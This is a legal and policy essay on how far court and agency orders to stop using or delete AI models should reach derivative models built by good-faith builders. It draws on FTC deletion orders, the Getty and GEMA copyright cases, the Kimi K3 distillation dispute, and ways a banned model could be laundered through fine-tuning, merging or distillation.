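# How far a court order against an AI model should reach: good-faith builders and model laundering

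## Court orders against AI models and the people who build on them

Courts and regulators have begun to order companies to stop using artificial intelligence models, or to destroy them, when the companies broke the law in making them. The violation usually involves the training data, as when a firm collects people's photographs under false pretences or copies songs without a licence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued the first such order in 2019.

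Developers routinely build new models from existing ones, so by the time a court issues an order against a model, other firms may already be running models derived from it. Many of them may be good-faith builders, meaning people or firms that built on the model without knowing, or having reason to know, of the legal wrong behind it. The court must therefore decide the order's derivative reach, which is how far it extends along the chain of derived models.

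### Weights, and how one model becomes another

A court order to destroy an AI model would destroy a file of numbers. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *The Deletion Remedy*, a law review article on orders to destroy models, Wilf-Townsend (2025) treats the weights as the core of the model because together they determine what output follows from a given input.

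Training finds good values for these numbers. In a case about the music generator Suno, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) described how the company started with random parameters (another word for weights) and adjusted them step by step, over many cycles and billions of calculations, using millions of complete recordings. The finished weights contain what the model has learned. The model does not store the recordings as audio files, but the main dispute in the case was whether it contains them in some other form.

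Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million, according to estimates that Wilf-Townsend cites. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can reproduce most of its abilities without paying to train it, so the weights are what a defendant most wants to keep and what other firms most want to build on. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and run.

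A newly trained model is often a starting point for further work. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call it a base model and point out that one firm may train it and another adapt it. The most common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which changes its weights by training it further on new data. If w is the original list of weights, fine-tuning produces w + Δ, where Δ is the set of changes. Some builders store only Δ, in a much smaller file that is unusable without the base model.

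Merging combines the weights of two or more models directly. The simplest version averages two models as a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their weights and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each model contributes. The models must have the same internal layout, and the method works best when both were derived from the same earlier model.

Distillation is more indirect. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design, and it need not contain any of the numbers that make up the teacher.

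All three methods produce a derivative model, and a model and all its derivatives form a model family. The physical link to the original is strong in a fine-tuned model, weaker in a merged one and possibly absent in a distilled one. An order against "copies" of the original weights would therefore cover some members of a family much more easily than others, while an order against anything that "originated" in those weights might cover them all.

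### What a court or agency can order

The mildest relevant order is an injunction against use. An injunction commands a party to do something or, more often, to stop doing something, and a party who disobeys risks a fine or even jail. A court could forbid a company to run, sell or distribute a model but let the company keep the file.

A deletion order requires the company to destroy the model. FTC officials have called this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers hand over what they gained. Wilf-Townsend thinks the name is misleading. Disgorgement is limited to gains that the wrong caused and must be proportionate to them, but the FTC's deletion orders have not required proof of causation or proportionality.

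Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503(b)) expressly says that a court "may" order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and of articles that someone could use to reproduce them. Congress was thinking of things like printing plates and film negatives. Margot Kaminski, in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, considers this a clearer source of authority than anything behind the FTC's orders. The provision on articles could matter a great deal for AI, because a model that produces copies of a protected song might qualify as such an article even if a court found that the weights were not themselves a copy.

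Winning a lawsuit does not entitle the plaintiff to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute over eBay's fixed-price sales, the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that an injunction should follow more or less automatically from infringement. A plaintiff who wants a permanent one must show that

- it has suffered an injury that nothing can fully repair;
- money would not be an adequate remedy;
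- the balance of hardships between plaintiff and defendant favours an injunction;
- the injunction would not harm the public interest.

Lower courts have since applied the test to copyright. The third factor compares only the two parties. A judge can consider the losses of a builder who is not a party only under the public interest, if at all, and the test sets no weight for those losses.

The FTC does not follow these four steps when it issues an order in its own proceedings. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, based the agency's authority to order deletion on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

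### The FTC's deletion orders

The first target was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC accused it of falsely telling Facebook users that it collected nothing that could identify them, then harvesting their personal information and using it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The 2019 order required the company to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that had originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

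In 2019 the FTC fined Google for harvesting children's data on YouTube but took no action against the resulting technology. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not reverse the value that ill-gotten data had added to Google's algorithm. The agency later moved towards that view. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, trained face recognition on its users' pictures. According to the FTC, it misled them about their control over this and about whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order against the company covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the users' information. Kaminski lists similar orders against Weight Watchers in 2022, Ring and Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and Avast in 2024.

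Because these orders cover models built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, any unlawful fraction of the training data requires deleting the entire model, whether or not that fraction contributed to the model's value or to any harm. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the cases the FTC brought, but he worries about applying the same words to a model with a vast training set and a small unlawful portion.

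The wording also affects whether an order covers derivative models. A fine-tuned version of a Cambridge Analytica algorithm would still have originated "in part" from the Facebook data, and arguably so would a student model distilled from it. The Everalbum wording seems a little narrower. The owner of a distilled student could argue that it was developed using the teacher's outputs, and that nobody used the photographs at that stage. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had yet addressed model deletion, so it is unclear how a judge would read either phrase.

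Rite Aid took the remedy beyond the defendant's own premises. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in its shops to flag suspected shoplifters, and the FTC objected to that use as well as to the handling of the data. Under the settlement, which the agency announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete its own models and also instruct third parties that had received the data to delete whatever models or algorithms they had trained on it. Christina Lee, in an article that Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's, sees this as a distinct remedy, closer to a product recall than to the surrender of wrongful gains. (For a model, a recall is an attempt to take it out of use everywhere, including copies held by people whom nobody sued.)

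Rite Aid's duty, however, was to pass on an instruction. Ignoring that instruction would not by itself have put a recipient in violation of the order, which was addressed to Rite Aid.

### When the builder's own weights are the problem

A court order can reach a builder in two ways. An order against the original developer may also cover the builder, as nearly happened to the recipients of Rite Aid's data. Or a rights holder may sue the builder directly, claiming that the weights on its servers are an infringing copy of a work. Such a suit can succeed without an earlier order against the developer, but only if the court accepts that a file of weights can be a copy, and European courts have disagreed on that.

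In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled for the AI company on this point. Getty, the photo agency, had sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI offered for download. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It relied instead on a rule against importing, possessing, selling or distributing an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. As the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, the judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights qualifies. But Getty had accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, and argued that it was enough that making the weights had involved copying. The judge called this argument "entirely misconceived" because, in her view, an article that has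 never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy.

She also found, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that making the weights available and having people download them in the UK amounted to importation, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the weights had been an infringing copy. So if she had ruled that they were, a British firm that downloaded Stable Diffusion for its business might have been an importer of infringing goods. The firm's ignorance would have protected it, but only until notice, the point at which a builder knows, or should know, that the model is under legal challenge.

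The ruling on the main point may still be overturned. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 from a judge who thought the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to argue the appeal before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

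One week after the Getty judgment, the Munich court reached the opposite result in a suit by GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised song lyrics by nine German authors, and that the parameters counted as a reproduction even if they held the lyrics only as probability values. The court granted most of GEMA's claims, including an injunction and damages, but dismissed one about the false attribution of altered lyrics, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) notes. The decision was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

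The same court considered the question again in GEMA's case against Suno, decided on July 31, 2026. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the lyrics, title and musical style of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno produced recognisable versions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found the matches too long and complex to be chance and concluded that the works had to be present in the parameters. It held that copyright law does not require a separate audio file, only that technical means can make the work perceptible. The court rejected Suno's arguments that its weights held only learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the resemblance.

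GEMA repeated its prompts, 176 times for one song and 124 for another, and by its own account submitted the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get such output, but much stronger evidence of memorisation. Two of the songs took only four and eight attempts, and even 176 seem far too few to arrive at somebody else's melody by luck. The judgment is not final, and Morrison Foerster expects the prompts to be a focal point on appeal.

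The British and German decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Getty conceded that the model's weights stored no copies, while GEMA set out to prove that the weights in its case did. An English court with GEMA's evidence could follow Mrs Justice Smith's reasoning and still find an infringing copy. If that is right, a builder's position depends on what its own derivative model can reproduce. A lightly fine-tuned model will probably have inherited whatever the original memorised, but a model distilled from the original may have inherited none of it, depending on which outputs it learned from. Innocence would help the builder less in Germany than in Britain, since a German court can grant an injunction against an infringer who was not at fault, and fault matters only for damages.

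The Suno order shows how a court can define its target by what a model contains. It forbids the company from storing the songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures", as happened in versions 3.5 and 4, and from offering such a model there. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. The order does not require Suno to delete anything. Whether a later version breached this part of the order would presumably depend on whether it still held the songs, not on its name or the models it was built from.

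### People outside the lawsuit

The Suno order forbids Suno to have third parties do the prohibited acts on its behalf, but it does not bind those third parties. US law also starts from the rule that a non-party, someone who did not take part in the lawsuit, is normally not bound by its result, because that person had no chance to contest it.

An injunction can bind people outside the lawsuit who knowingly help the defendant disobey it. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of the order. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic account of the limit in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930). A man had worked for a defendant who was under an injunction against infringing a patent. He left, set up on his own and sold the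 infringing product. Hand held that he was not in contempt, because he was acting for himself, and wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". The patent owner could still sue him separately.

The rule can treat two firms differently even if they hold identical model files. A firm that downloaded an open-weight model two years before the lawsuit and runs it for its own customers is not helping the developer evade the order, even if it has read about the order in the news. The exception is meant for a firm that accepts the weights from the developer after the order so that the developer's service can keep running from another address.

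The rule gives less protection to builders who rent access to a model. If the developer hosts their fine-tuned versions on its own servers, a court order to destroy the original model and everything made from it covers those versions too. The builders then lose their products, even though no court has ordered them to do anything.

When a court orders a model withdrawn, extending the order to the whole model family can close businesses that did nothing wrong and wipe out their reliance interest, which is what they spent, gave up or promised to others because they expected to keep using the model. But if the order covers only the original weights, the defendant can fine-tune or distil the banned model into a new one and carry on, which is known as model laundering. Innocent customers use the same techniques, and it may be impossible to tell from a file of weights whether a customer or the defendant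 made it.

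## What good-faith builders stand to lose

The idea of a reliance interest comes from contract law. In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), the American lawyers Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished three interests a court can protect when someone breaks a promise. It can protect the victim's restitution interest by making the promise-breaker hand back whatever they received. It can protect the expectation interest by putting the victim where they would be if the promise had been kept. Or it can protect the reliance interest by returning the victim to where they stood before the promise, making good what they spent or gave up because of it.

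Suppose a firm pays $10,000 to use a model and spends $200,000 adapting it, and customers have agreed to pay $350,000 for the finished product. If the supplier withdraws the model just before launch, the firm's restitution interest is $10,000, its reliance interest is $210,000, and its expectation interest is $350,000.

People can stake far more on a thing than they paid for it. In *Nurse v Barns*, an English case of 1664, the defendant had promised the plaintiff six months' use of some iron mills for £10. The jury awarded £500 because the plaintiff had laid in stock to run them. Open-weight models are often free. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they run. A court that looked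 only at licence fees would conclude that neither company had anything to lose.

The analogy with contract is limited because Fuller and Perdue were writing about claims against the person who made the promise. A builder who loses a model because of somebody else's lawsuit usually has no such person to sue. The plaintiff promised the builder nothing, and developers who give weights away commonly disclaim any warranty. The reliance interest therefore gives the builder no automatic right to compensation, but a judge can weigh the builder's loss when deciding how far an order should extend to derivative models.

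Fuller and Perdue wrote in their 1936 article that reliance could include opportunities a person passed up, so a start-up that turned down another developer's offer might count that offer too. They also thought a court should not knowingly leave someone better off than if the promise had been kept, so a builder whose product was already failing should not be able to attribute the whole cost of that failure to a court order.

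### What survives a change of model

A builder that loses its base model can often switch to another, so its loss depends on how much of its work it can reuse. A fine-tuned model has the weights w + Δ, where w is the base model's weights and Δ is the changes made by fine-tuning. Those changes fit only w, and they can't be applied at all to a base with a different internal layout. But the builder can train a new base on the examples it used to produce Δ. It can also reuse its test questions, though it has to collect the answers again.

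| Part of the loss | What survives a switch | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on tuning and testing | Training examples, test questions, most of the surrounding software, staff experience | The altered weights, instructions adjusted to the old model's habits, test results and safety approvals |
| Cost of moving to another base | Savings from reusing the old examples and tests | Engineers' time, computing for the new training, the expense of running two systems during the change |
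| Contracts with customers | Contracts for a service that another model can deliver on time | Contracts for a particular model, or for a deadline or standard the builder can no longer meet |
| Harm to the builder's customers | Service after the replacement works properly | Losses during the interruption, and work that customers built around the old model's behaviour |

A judge adding up these losses could easily count some of them twice. A firm might, for example, have spent $250,000 on training examples and tests, and $150,000 on computing and safety checks for one model. To move to a new base model, it would have to repeat the $150,000 of work and pay engineers $50,000 to refit its software, for a loss of $200,000. The original $400,000 would not be a further loss, because the firm would keep the examples and tests, and the repeated work would replace the rest. If no substitute existed,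 the firm would lose most of the $400,000, less whatever it had already earned from the product.

A more expensive replacement is harder to classify. In July 2026 DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that a model from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", as Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) reported. A builder that had to replace such a model with a more expensive one would pay higher bills every month. In Fuller and Perdue's scheme this is mostly an expectation loss, because the builder loses a good bargain, not money it spent believing the bargain would last. If the bargain was good only because the developer broke the law, the builder has a weak claim to keep it, though the claim is stronger if the builder signed fixed-price contracts in reliance on the low cost.

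Some of the loss may also pass to the builder's customers. US contract law can excuse a builder from performing when an official order makes performance impracticable. The excuse would probably fail if another model could do the job, even at a higher price. If it succeeded, the builder would escape liability and its customer would go without the service.

Those customers usually did not choose the model and may not know its name. IANS reported that Airbnb uses a customised version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Another customised version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Under the *eBay* test for injunctions, harm to such customers fits the public interest factor better than a builder's lost profits do. That harm grows each day the service is down, so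 the time a builder needs to switch models matters at least as much as the cost of switching.

### How long a switch takes

The best figures come from an investigation by two US House committees into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published a joint report on November 20, 2026.

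DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

If other firms resemble DoorDash, the reliance interest is concentrated in a few deeply embedded models, so an average switching time would mislead a court. An order that took effect in thirty days would barely disturb most of DoorDash's uses but could leave one system broken for five months. A judge would need to ask about particular systems, and would learn very little from the number of derivative models a firm runs.

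The six months is an estimate by one large company, DoorDash, not a record of a completed switch. The company also had some reason to tell a sceptical committee that leaving Chinese models would be easy. Its engineers could presumably do the work faster than a start-up with three employees, although a small firm may have fewer systems to change. Switching would also be harder for a thousand firms that all had to do it in the same month than for one firm working at its own pace.

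Anysphere has more at stake in a single model. It built its flagship, Composer 2, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). To leave Kimi, it would have to repeat that training on another base and match the quality its customers are used to. The company told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it had made no decision and set no timetable. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion. Part of that price was presumably for Composer 2, so SpaceX now has a stake in the base model too.

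The committees' chairmen compared the situation to the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion "rip and replace" programme. Models are probably cheaper to replace than that equipment. DoorDash says it can swap most of its models almost immediately, which a rural phone company could not do with its radio masts. But models may be harder to find. The chairmen pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

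### How many models descend from one

Popular open-weight models can have a very large number of derivatives, meaning models that other developers build from them. Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models based on Qwen in late 2025 (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025) and more than 200,000 by April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*). These are the company's own totals, and it benefits from looking popular, but they are consistent with the trend on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. During 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama there in the number of new derivatives uploaded each month.

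*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It linked fine-tuned models to their parents and used uploaders' descriptions to see which traits were passed down. The family trees varied widely in size and structure. From parent to descendant, licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in violation of the original developer's terms, and the descriptions became shorter and relied more on automatically generated text.

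The drift in licences matters for judging good faith. A builder who starts from a third-generation model may check its licence and find that it permits everything, even though the person who uploaded the model had no right to grant those terms.

Many models on the site lack even that much information. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz et al., 2025) describes most models on the site as poorly documented. It could chart only the documented part directly, and proposes a way to infer missing family links from regularities in how people train models. Any family tree that relies on uploaders' own declarations will therefore be too small, and possibly too shallow, since one missing link can cut off every later generation.

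The counts are also a weak measure of reliance. Hugging Face hosts abandoned experiments, student projects and near-identical copies in different file formats, and nobody would suffer much if these disappeared. The counts also miss models that a company fine-tunes on its own servers and never uploads. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out more generally that people can run open models on any adequate hardware, so no central source has complete data on their spread. A court could learn that a model has 200,000 known derivatives and still not know how many businesses its order would close.

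Cursor shows that the origin of a valuable derivative model can remain unknown to customers. In November 2025, users noticed that its new coding tool sometimes switched to Chinese characters, and many in the industry guessed that it was built on a Chinese model. According to the House committees, the origin of the later Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, then named Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a technical report. Until then, customers could not have learned from public information whether Anysphere depended on Moonshot.

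### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 US officials began to threaten action against a model that American firms were about to build on. The executive branch could use sanctions, export controls or federal purchasing rules without seeking a court order, so it would not first have to satisfy the *eBay* test or prove its case at trial. Losing a base model to sanctions could harm a builder as much as losing it to an injunction.

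In mid-July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that drew attention for its results in coding and reasoning. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3.

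Kratsios made a second allegation, about hardware. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". This would have broken US export rules, while the distillation would have broken the American labs' terms of service, as described by Stan (2026), in *White House*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the distillation "a heist". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. (US companies had accused Chinese developers of distillation before, but those accusations had not threatened a particular model in this way.)

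Many AI researchers were unconvinced, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) collected their objections. They said the government had shown no proof, and some pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the government's timeline. Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so the government's account implied that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in fifteen days.

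Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic announced on June 30 that the US government had lifted export controls on Fable and that the company would restore customers' access. "Restore" implies that some customers had used the model earlier. A developer can also build most of a model by other means and train it on a teacher's outputs only in a short final stage. The dates make it unlikely that K3 owed most of its abilities to Fable 5, but they do not rule out some distillation from Fable, and they have no bearing on distillation from older American models.

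The sceptics' point about copyright, which concerns what the law could do, is stronger. Without copyright in the outputs, Anthropic could not easily argue that K3's weights were an infringing copy, as GEMA argued about song lyrics in Munich. Anthropic could sue for breach of its terms of service, but only against someone who had accepted them, and an American firm would not have accepted them just by downloading K3. A trade secret claim might reach a builder who had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly, but it is doubtful that answers Anthropic sells to the public can be secret.

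Moonshot released the weights for download on July 27, five days after the accusation (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The same day, China's commerce ministry replied that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

American businesses, including Cursor and DoorDash, were already using Moonshot's models. Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, soon joined them by building its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on K3. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported the move on August 23. Harvey said Tenet delivered state-of-the-art performance on complex legal tasks and promising cost savings.

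The effect on these firms would depend on how the government worded a ban. A ban on K3 and its derivatives would cover Harvey Tenet but not Composer 2, because Anysphere started from the older K2.5. A ban on all Moonshot models would cover both. A ban on anything developed with outputs taken from American models might also cover both, if the government could show that Moonshot had used such outputs for K2.5 as well.

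#### The argument over a ban

The prospect of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models alarmed small companies first. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, sent the administration letters from nearly 200 start-ups. The signatories, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards instead of a ban. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). Nearly half of the start-ups the association surveyed had products running directly on Chinese open weights (Huxiu, *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施*, 2026).

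The survey makes widespread disruption plausible, but the claim about hundreds of closures is a prediction by companies lobbying against the ban. DoorDash's experience suggests that many products built on Qwen could switch quickly if another model were good enough and cheap enough. The House chairmen, who want American firms to stop using Chinese models, conceded in November that US developers had yet to offer an open alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility, so a start-up with thin margins might be technically able to switch and still go out of business.

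Larger companies joined in on July 24, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published an open letter in defence of open-weight models. By July 28 it had 133 signatories, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories objected to treating lawful distillation as theft and feared that a ban would set a precedent harmful to American open models. Nvidia and Anthropic both have an obvious interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on and Anthropic sells a competing product.

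*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that a ban would not remove the models from the rest of the world. Foreign developers would keep using them, and so would attackers. This is a serious problem if the ban is meant to prevent cyberattacks, but less of one if it is meant to stop Moonshot profiting from a wrong in the American market.

Raleigh (2026), however, argued in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* that China offers cheap models to make other countries dependent on it. If Raleigh is right, builders' reliance on these models is part of the danger, and protecting it would reward the strategy. The House chairmen made a similar point about Huawei. A congressional committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was affordable, and the cost of removing it grew. Similarly, if a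 plaintiff waits three years to challenge a model, innocent people can keep building on it during that time.

#### What the government had done by December 2026

The executive branch had so far issued accusations and warnings. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named Moonshot and five other Chinese developers in a joint advisory. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the developers' strategy. If the dates are correct, the alleged extraction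 covers the period when Moonshot made K2.5, the base of Composer 2.

The two House committees then made twelve recommendations in their November report. They want the government to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These recommendations are not binding, and by early December the executive branch appeared to have neither banned Kimi models nor imposed sanctions on Moonshot.

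Diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. Even before the K3 dispute, the administration had held off adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, attributed the delay to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. A listing restricts what American suppliers may sell to the named company, but it would not by itself require Harvey or anyone else to delete weights they already had.

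Builders have kept their models but must plan in case they lose them. Anysphere is considering the expense of leaving Kimi, although no one has ordered it to. The threat of a ban can impose part of the cost of a ban without the findings of fact that would accompany a court order.

### Builders who avoid asking

The main objection to protecting reliance is that it may reward ignorance. If a court spares builders who did not know about a legal wrong, a builder does better by not finding out. It can choose the cheapest model, ask no questions about the training data and claim to be an innocent victim when the order comes. A rival that investigated, found a problem and paid more for a cleaner model would be at a disadvantage.

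US law already has a doctrine, wilful blindness, for the most blatant cases. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. It required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

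That test would catch a builder who told its engineers to keep a model's origins out of their emails, but not one who simply never asked about them. This report's definition of a good-faith builder is stricter, because it also excludes anyone who had reason to know of the wrong. A firm that could have found a pending lawsuit by searching for the model's name does not qualify, even if nobody ran the search. A builder who didn't ask qualifies only if reasonable questions would not have revealed the wrong.

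The objection still has some force, because builders who ask reasonable questions often find nothing. A builder can check the licence, look for litigation and ask the developer what it trained on. But it usually cannot tell from the weights whether the developer used another company's outputs, and a dishonest developer will not admit it. If the law demanded an investigation beyond builders' abilities, almost no builder could show good faith. Small firms would suffer most, since large ones can afford lawyers and technical audits.

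A more sensible demand is that builders record which model and version they used, where and when they downloaded it, what licence came with it and what checks they made. This takes little effort and gives a court better evidence than the builder's memory. The House committees have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product that would help buyers trace their origins. Such a list could not prove that a base model was lawful, but a builder who refused to keep one would find it harder to plead ignorance later. Concealing the base model from customers is a separate matter. Anysphere knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi, but its silence about that is not evidence that it knew of any wrongdoing by Moonshot.

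Courts would also have to decide what counts as notice. The House committees named Moonshot when they opened their inquiry in April, amid concern about unauthorised distillation (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Kratsios made his specific accusation about K3 before anyone could download the weights. On one view, every American firm that downloaded K3 therefore had notice.

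This seems too strict. An official's social media post without evidence is not a legal challenge to a model, and treating it as one would let an official quickly strip thousands of builders of protection. General suspicion is an even worse basis. The September advisory named six of the leading Chinese developers, and Beijing accuses American firms of the same conduct, so hardly any builder could claim to have had no notice. A lawsuit or formal proceeding that identifies the model and the alleged wrong would be a fairer trigger. The September advisory falls between such a proceeding and a social media post, and a judge might reasonably expect a builder who had read it to ask Moonshot for an explanation.

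Whether a builder had notice does not settle how much it should invest afterward. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980) that people rely too heavily on a promise when they know someone will reimburse them if it fails. A builder who expects a court to spare large investments has a similar incentive to invest more. A judge can reduce that incentive by considering when the builder spent the money and whether it could have avoided the expense. If someone sued Moonshot over K3 next spring, the months of work Harvey had already put into Tenet would deserve some weight, but a decision to rebuild its other products on K3 after the suit began would deserve very little.

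## How a banned model can return under another name

A company that must give up a model still has its engineers, its computers and usually its training data. If it can turn the model into a derivative that the order doesn't cover, it loses very little. It would use fine-tuning, merging, distillation or several of these in a row, as its customers do. How easily a court could recognise the original in the new model depends on how much of it the chosen method carries over.

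### Fine-tuning and merging

Because fine-tuning starts from the banned weights, the new model usually keeps most of the original's abilities. It also keeps most of the original's defects, including memorised text, unless the new training removes them.

Changing an existing model in this way typically takes orders of magnitude less computing than training one from scratch, according to *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how to tell whether one language model descends from another. The study also measured how closely derived models still resemble their parents, by giving each model 3,000 short prompts and comparing the first token it produced. Among all the candidates, the true parent was the closest match for 93% of the derived models in one collection and 89% in another.

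Merging a banned model with another dilutes its weights. If a defendant merges the two in equal parts, the banned model contributes half of each weight in the result. After two more equal merges with other models, its share is an eighth. An eighth would still satisfy the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part", but a model's abilities don't shrink in proportion to that share. A court would have to test whether the merged model still had the ability or defect at issue.

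### Distillation

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version of distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a teacher model, records its answers and fine-tunes a different model on the pairs. The developer never needs the teacher's weights, so destroying them achieves less than it seems to if the defendant has already saved a few million answers.

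A developer with full access to the teacher can use more than its answers. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a student can learn to match those probabilities. One form of the objective that Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, set out is

Loss = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v | n) · [log p_T(v | n) − log p_S(v | n)]

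Here n runs over the N positions in the training text and v over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v | n) at position n, and the student gives it p_S(v | n). Training changes the student's weights to minimize the loss, which reaches zero only when both models give every token the same probability at every position.

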